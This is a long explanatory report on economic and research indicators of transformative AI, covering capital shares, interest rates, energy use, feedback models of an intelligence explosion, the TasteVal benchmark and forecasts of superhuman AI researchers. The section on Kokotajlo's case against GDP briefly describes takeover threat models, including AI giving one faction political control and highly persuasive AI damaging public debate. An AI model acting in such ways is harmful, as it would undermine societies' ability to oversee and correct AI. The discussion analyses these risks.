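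2. Simulate new histories from this model and refit it to each of them, which allows for errors in the fitted trend.
3. Simulate the years after 2019 around the trend's 2010 level, as if the trend had gone flat in 2010.
4. Find where the average of the latest year of real data falls among the simulated values.

A reading between the 80th and 95th percentiles is mild evidence of a transformation, and a higher reading is strong evidence. A reading at or below the 20th percentile is evidence against one.

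If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a 20% chance of a mild or strong reading, so we would expect two or three such readings out of twelve, but there were six. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the indicators overlap and using 2010 as the reference counts old trends as evidence. For example, a share that has risen by half a point a year since 1997 would be eight points above its 2010 level by 2026, which could easily earn a strong reading even though the rise has not sped up.

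The lab's own notes describe the two strong readings, the capital share and the share of software and R&D, as continuing their historical upward trends. The lab chose the 2010 reference because it considers the persistence of such trends relevant. That is reasonable for a slow transformation that began decades ago, but it means the strong readings are not evidence of a change since generative AI arrived. Output and productivity growth, the indicators that an explosion would move most directly, were neutral.

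### Machines that make machines

The network-adjusted capital share is the most unusual of the lab's indicators. It measures how much of the money spent on a product goes to owners of capital, counting payments throughout the supply chain.

Suppose a robot costs $100. Its maker pays its workers $30, keeps $30 as income on its capital and spends $40 on parts. The parts supplier pays $10 to its workers and $30 to the owners of its capital, and buys nothing from other firms. The robot maker's capital income is 30% of the price, but the network-adjusted capital share is 60%, because it also includes the $30 paid to the owners of the supplier's capital.

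At a share of 100%, no payment in the chain would go to a worker. If the products included the machines in that chain, the machines could build more of themselves without human labour, and their number would no longer depend on the number of available workers. The lab tracks electronics separately and also records the highest share in any sector, because this process could begin in one part of the economy. In July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share was below its peak earlier in the century.

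A high capital share does not prove that machines have replaced people. Nordhaus points out that capital income includes mineral royalties and some income that is really pay for work. A monopoly can also raise its capital share by charging more. And even if workers received only 2% of the price, production would stop without them unless their step had been automated.

### Interest rates as a forecast

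All these indicators describe an economy that has already begun to change. Long-term interest rates could give a warning years earlier, because they depend on what savers and borrowers expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that expectations of either explosive growth or human extinction would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

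People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract lenders. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule,

*r* = *ρ* + *g* ÷ *ε*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption and *ε* measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. Chow and colleagues take *ρ* as 1% and *ε* as 1. Growth of 1% per person then gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 1% yearly risk adds about one point.

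Nobody is certain that growth will reach 30%, and uncertainty weakens the signal a great deal. Suppose people think growth might stay at 1% for 20 years and then jump to 30% for ten, and otherwise will remain at 1% throughout. With the same values of *ρ* and *ε*, the 30-year interest rate would be:

| Probability of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
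| 90% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only a third of a percentage point to interest rates, because a bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which people are poor and its payout is worth most to them. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not think explosive growth is likely, but weak evidence that they think it is impossible.

In a forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that the 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

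### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Investors who expect AI to transform the economy soon may be unable to profit from that belief. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that a bet on rising interest rates ties up an investor's money until they are either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. A sensible believer would spend more now instead. Something like tens of millions of people would have to do so to move interest rates, and a few well-informed investors could not move them on their own. This objection is strongest for a sudden explosion in growth, because if rates rose gradually beforehand, an early investor could take the profit while it was still useful.

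The Ramsey rule also assumes that people value extra money less as they consume more, which might not hold. Chow and colleagues concede that new products could keep extra money valuable however much people consume, and that people who care only about their relative position would gain nothing from growth that lifted everyone. Uncertainty lowers interest rates too, since people save more when they fear a bad outcome. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects more generally that economic growth can take different forms, so its effect on rates is unclear.

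Average growth also matters less if the gains go to a few people. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%. Yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. Owners of shares get rich, while people who buy safe bonds may become poorer and more anxious to save. In an earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates instead rise long before the technology arrives, because wealth determines how much AI labour each household will control and households compete for that labour.

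Central bankers also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has raised his estimate of the long-run real rate slightly because of higher productivity, while its chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates. Without agreement on the direction of the effect, we can't infer a forecast of AI directly from the level of interest rates.

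### What bond markets have done

The 30-year real interest rate reached 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the US Treasury resumed selling 30-year inflation-protected bonds in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026). It had risen about 1.5 percentage points since the end of 2022. In the example above, a rise of this size would mean the probability of explosive growth had gone from zero to about 37%.

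The timing of the rise in long-run real interest rates does not support the reading that news about AI caused it. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied four daily estimates of the long-run real rate, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around major AI releases, when much of the increase should have occurred if AI news had caused it. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the increase and news about monetary policy for none of it, so most of the rise remains unexplained. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to big jumps in real rates after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start of the war between the United States and Iran, neither of which was related to AI.

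Bond markets do appear to react to AI, but in the unexpected direction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predictions for general AI earlier.

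Under the standard theory, such a fall means that investors expected slower growth in consumption, more uncertainty or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations compatible with faster growth. AI might shift wealth to people who save more, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

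The size of the reaction also depends on which releases we include. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With these releases included, the combined effect of all AI releases was hard to distinguish from zero. Looking only at release dates also misses what investors learn gradually, such as from AI companies' revenue. The tracker's interest-rate reading moved from neutral in an earlier version to mild in July, but for these reasons the change is very weak evidence of a coming explosion.

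### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Growth might be the wrong thing to watch even if we could forecast it perfectly. In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that what matters most is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could easily come before world output speeds up. He gave several ways it might happen:

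- Speeding up the whole economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers in many jobs. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be enough to give one political faction control.
- New products need factories, testing and customers, which can take years. A political or military takeover can be quicker.
- Rival governments might keep their best AI secret instead of selling its services.
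- AI that is very good at persuasion could damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer deal with the other risks.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Someone who watched only world output would have noticed the change after much of the conquest was over.

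A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by ancient standards, then by 0.39% a year until 1700 and 0.76% until 1820. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output. He still argued that decisive events could come early in the acceleration, before observers agreed that it was more than a recovery from a bad period.

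Christiano was not convinced either. He expects companies to develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so each generation of AI will have time to speed up the economy before a substantially better one appears. The AI theorist Yudkowsky, whose position is far more extreme than Kokotajlo's, mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, without any period of explosive growth.

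The dispute depends on how long a capability takes to affect output and how long it takes to lead to an irreversible event. Economic data can measure only the first delay, which looks long so far. Normal growth therefore does not show that AI is still far from being dangerous, though it remains good evidence that rapid economic expansion has not begun.

### Energy, robots and factories

Rapid economic growth would need many more machines, and counting machines is easier than measuring the value of services. A useful measure would be how long the stock of robots and factories takes to double when other machines do nearly all the work of building them.

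Suppose a set of automated factories and mines can produce a copy of itself in 18 months, and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year. The stock grows by about 57% a year (67% minus 10%) and doubles in roughly a year and a half. If each copy took ten years to build, new equipment would only replace what wore out, and the stock would not grow. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines can reproduce much faster than they wear out. AI Frontiers' estimate that a fully automated economy would double about every year assumes that they can.

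A short doubling time is weak evidence of explosive growth while the stock of robots is small. A robot company can go from making 1,000 robots a year to 2,000 and then 4,000 by hiring more people, as car and phone makers once did. The evidence would be stronger if the doubling time stayed short after robots had become a large part of all industrial equipment, and if the human hours needed to build each robot kept falling. The network-adjusted capital share should rise over the same period.

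AI investment is already growing at an explosive rate. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, cite forecasts of roughly twice as much for 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so the spending reflects how much the firms expect to earn. The spending is not evidence that machines are building machines, because people still construct the data centres and the money comes largely from the firms' other business or from investors.

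Energy use is harder to disguise than accounting profits, and a large industrial expansion would probably raise it. If physical output doubled in a year while the energy needed per unit fell by a fifth, energy use would rise by 60%. In July 2026, growth in US energy consumption was close to its historical average, and growth in electricity generation was slightly above it. New data centres could explain an increase in electricity use without any wider expansion.

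Nordhaus doubts that explosive growth must use much more energy. ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s, drew about 150 kilowatts, and a modern desktop draws about 75 watts. Energy use per calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion. This is a good reason not to treat energy as a firm limit on an economy of software and other digital services, but it applies much less to steel, cement and transport, where physics sets a minimum energy use and efficiency improves slowly. An expansion of robots and factories should therefore show up in energy data, while explosive growth confined to software might barely change energy use.

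## When faster progress becomes an intelligence explosion

An explosion confined to software might barely change energy use or economic output, so the first evidence would have to come from the pace of AI progress. METR estimates that this pace has roughly doubled at Anthropic. That estimate alone does not show whether an explosion has begun, because three different histories would produce the same doubling.

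| | Pace this year | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 2× | 1× | 1× |
| Steady faster pace | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Acceleration that feeds itself | 2× | 3× | 5× |

A company that moves to a larger class of model gets a one-time jump, while a better training method could give it a faster but steady pace. Faster progress becomes an intelligence explosion only if the acceleration sustains itself, which requires each improvement in AI to add enough research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

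### The feedback model

Economists usually analyse this with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, and leaving out a constant that depends on the units, it is

*g* = *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *S*<sup>−*β*</sup>

- *g* is the growth rate of software.
- *S* is the level of software, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of compute.
- *R* is research effort.
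- *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire. Suppose *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5. Once software is four times as good, the same staff improve it at half the original rate (4<sup>−0.5</sup>), and the company needs 2.7 times as much research effort to restore the original rate.

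Once AI does all the research, effort grows with the software. If software becomes twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *R* is then proportional to *S*, and the formula becomes

*g* = *S*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>.

Progress accelerates only if *λ* is larger than *β*. Each doubling of software takes 2<sup>−(*λ*−*β*)</sup> times as long as the one before. This factor is 0.87 if *λ* − *β* is 0.2 and 1.15 if it is −0.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

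| | *λ* − *β* = 0.2 | *λ* − *β* = 0 | *λ* − *β* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| All ten | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to less than four years however many doublings there are, so the formula goes to infinity at a definite date. Some limit would interrupt the growth before then. In the slowing case, there is no explosion, even though AI does all the research from the start and software still becomes a thousand times better. Good's conclusion that machines designing better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion therefore depends on an assumption about *λ* and *β*.

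Even in the slowing case, full automation could make progress much faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. Progress would speed up when these automated researchers started work, then gradually slow down.

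### The condition before full automation

AI does not yet do all the research, so effort still depends partly on people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that also covers this stage. Progress accelerates without extra staff or chips if

return to research × effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of software > 1.

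The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimates the return to research at about 1. A one-point gain takes about 15% better software, so the next point requires about 15% more research effort to arrive as quickly as the last. The condition for an intelligence explosion therefore holds if one extra ECI point makes AI useful enough to raise total research effort by 15%.

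The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was still unclear. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, as the median answer in the company's March survey suggests, each point added about 9%. In October, staff informally estimated a 12-fold gain, but by then Claude Fable 5.1 was about 22 points above 3.7 Sonnet, which implies about 12% per point. Both figures are probably too high, since people overestimate their own gains and labour is only one part of research effort. Both are also averages, so the most recent points may have added more if, as Cunningham and colleagues think, the gain per point is rising.

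*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can add research labour. Better AI can do its existing tasks with less compute, and it can take over tasks that only people could do before. Suppose people must still do 10% of the work, and a doubling of the technology reduces this to 7%. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to about 14 times. Reducing the compute AI needs for the other 90% would not raise that limit.

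### Davidson's three links

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, divides the feedback loop into three links. In November 2026 he considered what METR's assessment of Anthropic implied for each link, holding compute fixed.

| Link | Measures that bear on it | Davidson's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI → more research labour | researcher uplift, staff surveys, the R&D Automation Index | much stronger than he had thought |
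| More labour → more total research effort | the pace of progress when labour grows faster than compute | slightly stronger |
| More effort → more capable AI | growth in software compared with growth in effort | a bit stronger |

He bases his first conclusion on the size of the gain in ECI points by Anthropic's models. It would have taken about two years at the old rate, and he would have expected that gain to add far less labour than METR's findings imply.

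Davidson considers the findings definite but not overwhelming evidence for accelerating progress, and thinks it "could still go either way". He is more confident that full automation is near than that it would cause an explosion. Even without an explosion, he expects automation to make progress much faster. In the first version of his post, he wrote that it would be two to three times faster, which is modest if the pace has already doubled with people still involved.

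### Estimates of the return to research

The return to research, *r*, is *λ* ÷ *β*, so a fully automated company accelerates if *r* is above 1. Researchers can estimate it from the past. If software has grown at a constant rate, growing effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty, which makes

*r* = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort,

with both rates as logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software and effort both tripled each year, which gives exactly 1. Other published estimates of software progress give very different answers.

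| Yearly gain in software | *r* if effort triples each year | *r* if effort grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3× | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if *r* stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the uncertainty in both growth rates is large enough that *r* could be above or below 1, and past returns may not continue. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

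### The case for a compute bottleneck

Researchers test ideas by training models. If AI provides ten times as much labour but the company has the same chips, it cannot run ten times as many experiments of the same size. How much this matters depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. The table uses the CES formula from the discussion of Anthropic's code, gives labour and compute equal weights, and holds compute fixed.

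| *σ* | Research effort with 10× labour | With 100× labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 5.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from AI companies' past spending. Their basic model implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes, so compute would not prevent an explosion. A second model, which allows for experiments that must grow with the largest training runs, puts *σ* close to zero. The data on wages and research compute are too poor to show which model is right.

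The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict large-scale results. If ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, companies have to test them at close to full scale, and they have enough chips for only a few such tests. If small experiments are reliable guides, the same chips can test many more ideas. AI researchers might also find better ways to make these predictions.

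A *σ* of 1 would not remove the problem either. With equal weights, doubling labour alone multiplies effort by only 1.4. If labour grew in proportion to software and nothing else changed, the return to research would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, which would lower that requirement, but nobody has measured by how much.

### What 2026 adds to the compute debate

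METR's assessment is the first evidence from a company where labour may have grown much faster than compute. If AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, and software used to supply two thirds of progress, then software research became about twice as fast. In the table's terms, that speedup would require almost unlimited labour if *σ* is 0.5, or an uplift of about 5 if *σ* is 0.8.

The evidence therefore counts against a very strict bottleneck but does not rule out one that appears later. Davidson finds it most plausible that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. On 12 November he wrote that the evidence ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse, but six days later he claimed only that it counted against the most extreme view. The argument also fails if compute for experiments grew unusually fast, because METR's confident finding is about compute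 for training.

Compute could also limit how much better algorithms help, since many past improvements helped much more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, where capability is training compute multiplied by either the level of algorithms or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, capability is 100, and making the algorithms a hundred times better changes nothing unless training compute also increases. But past algorithms may suit large runs only because companies expected to keep scaling up. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for different improvements.

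Some bottlenecks have little to do with chips. A large training run can take three months or more, which limits how often a new generation can appear, although companies can keep improving a finished model with further training. AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of a training budget, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total cost falls by almost half, but eliminating the rest of that process's cost would save only about 1% of what remains. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary speedup a growth spurt, and for a while it could look just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

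### TasteVal and research taste

A company short of compute can get further by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this part of research taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The eight tasks are secret, but the paper gives an unused one as an example, which is to choose the best training data from a large collection of unfiltered web pages. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI coding agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

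The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and compute budget. They compared each model with the best expert attempt. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

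The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration, doubling about every 15 months over the whole period. Both trends can be true because scores often rise slowly towards the end of a run, so a slightly better researcher may reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. TasteVal is therefore evidence that AI can save experiment compute, but not that its discoveries are improving at an accelerating rate.

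None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a structural component new to the literature, and the human experts' submissions contained none either. The benchmark therefore mainly tests how well participants combine and tune known methods, and the result is little evidence of whether AI is less inventive than people. The models also had weaknesses the best experts did not. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just chance.

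TasteVal's tasks are better defined than most research at an AI company. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. TasteVal also gives the model a problem to solve, whereas a researcher has to decide which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing.

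Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, after converting it to a doubling every 4.6 ECI points. The share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste in choosing problems improves just as fast and that results from one chip also apply to a company's whole research programme.

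### Forecasts after METR's assessment

Cotra estimates that AI already makes researchers at Anthropic about ten times as fast. If better models keep raising that uplift, each generation should arrive sooner than the last. She writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But she also argues that the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace, so a high uplift today does not guarantee further acceleration.

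The AI Futures Project forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance of AI being able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

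| Method | Main assumption | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend in research taste | the recent pace continues without speeding up | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported uplift | it grows exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | AI takes over tasks at the recent rate | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per ECI point | this gain keeps rising in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
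| Filter the group's own model | AI made progress 1.7× as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share much of their data. Several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. The February forecast keeps only the few simulations that reach 1.7 by November. It therefore relies on a model that had just failed an important test, and the group has not worked out why it failed. Also assuming that AI's contribution was only 1.2 in May makes the forecast later.

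More cautious researchers mostly doubt the feedback rather than the speed-up. Davidson is less convinced of an explosion than the AI Futures Project. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### Cotra's early indicators

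Before METR's assessment, Cotra had listed the evidence she would most like to see. Mogensen and Stockton summarise her proposals:

- *Productivity inside AI companies.* This is where a feedback loop in research would appear first.
- *Pull requests that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed.* The usual figure for AI-written code includes code that people still check line by line.
- *Decision-making authority.* A company that lets AI choose research directions has removed a human bottleneck that counts of code would miss.
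- *Randomised trials.* AI companies could run them when they introduce new models to their own staff.
- *Internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule.* A company could not then hide a large lead by releasing only slightly better products.
- *Regular forecasts.* The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters about the next six months, year and five years, so that people can later check whose view of AI was right.

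Most of these indicators concern the link from capable AI to research labour. To study the other two links, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling may be too small a change to ask about. In the CES formula, twice the labour raises effort by a factor of 1.33 if *σ* is 0.5 and 1.41 if *σ* is 1, a difference too small for managers to judge. With ten times the labour, the factors are 1.8 and 3.2.

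Companies may not want competitors to see such figures. Companies could report the figures to an organisation that publishes only industry totals, but Cotra notes that with so few leading companies, people could guess whose numbers they were. A government agency could collect the figures in confidence, as central banks do with information from banks. She prefers publication because researchers are still working out which indicators matter, and because a small agency might not interpret them quickly enough or convince the public when it raised an alarm.
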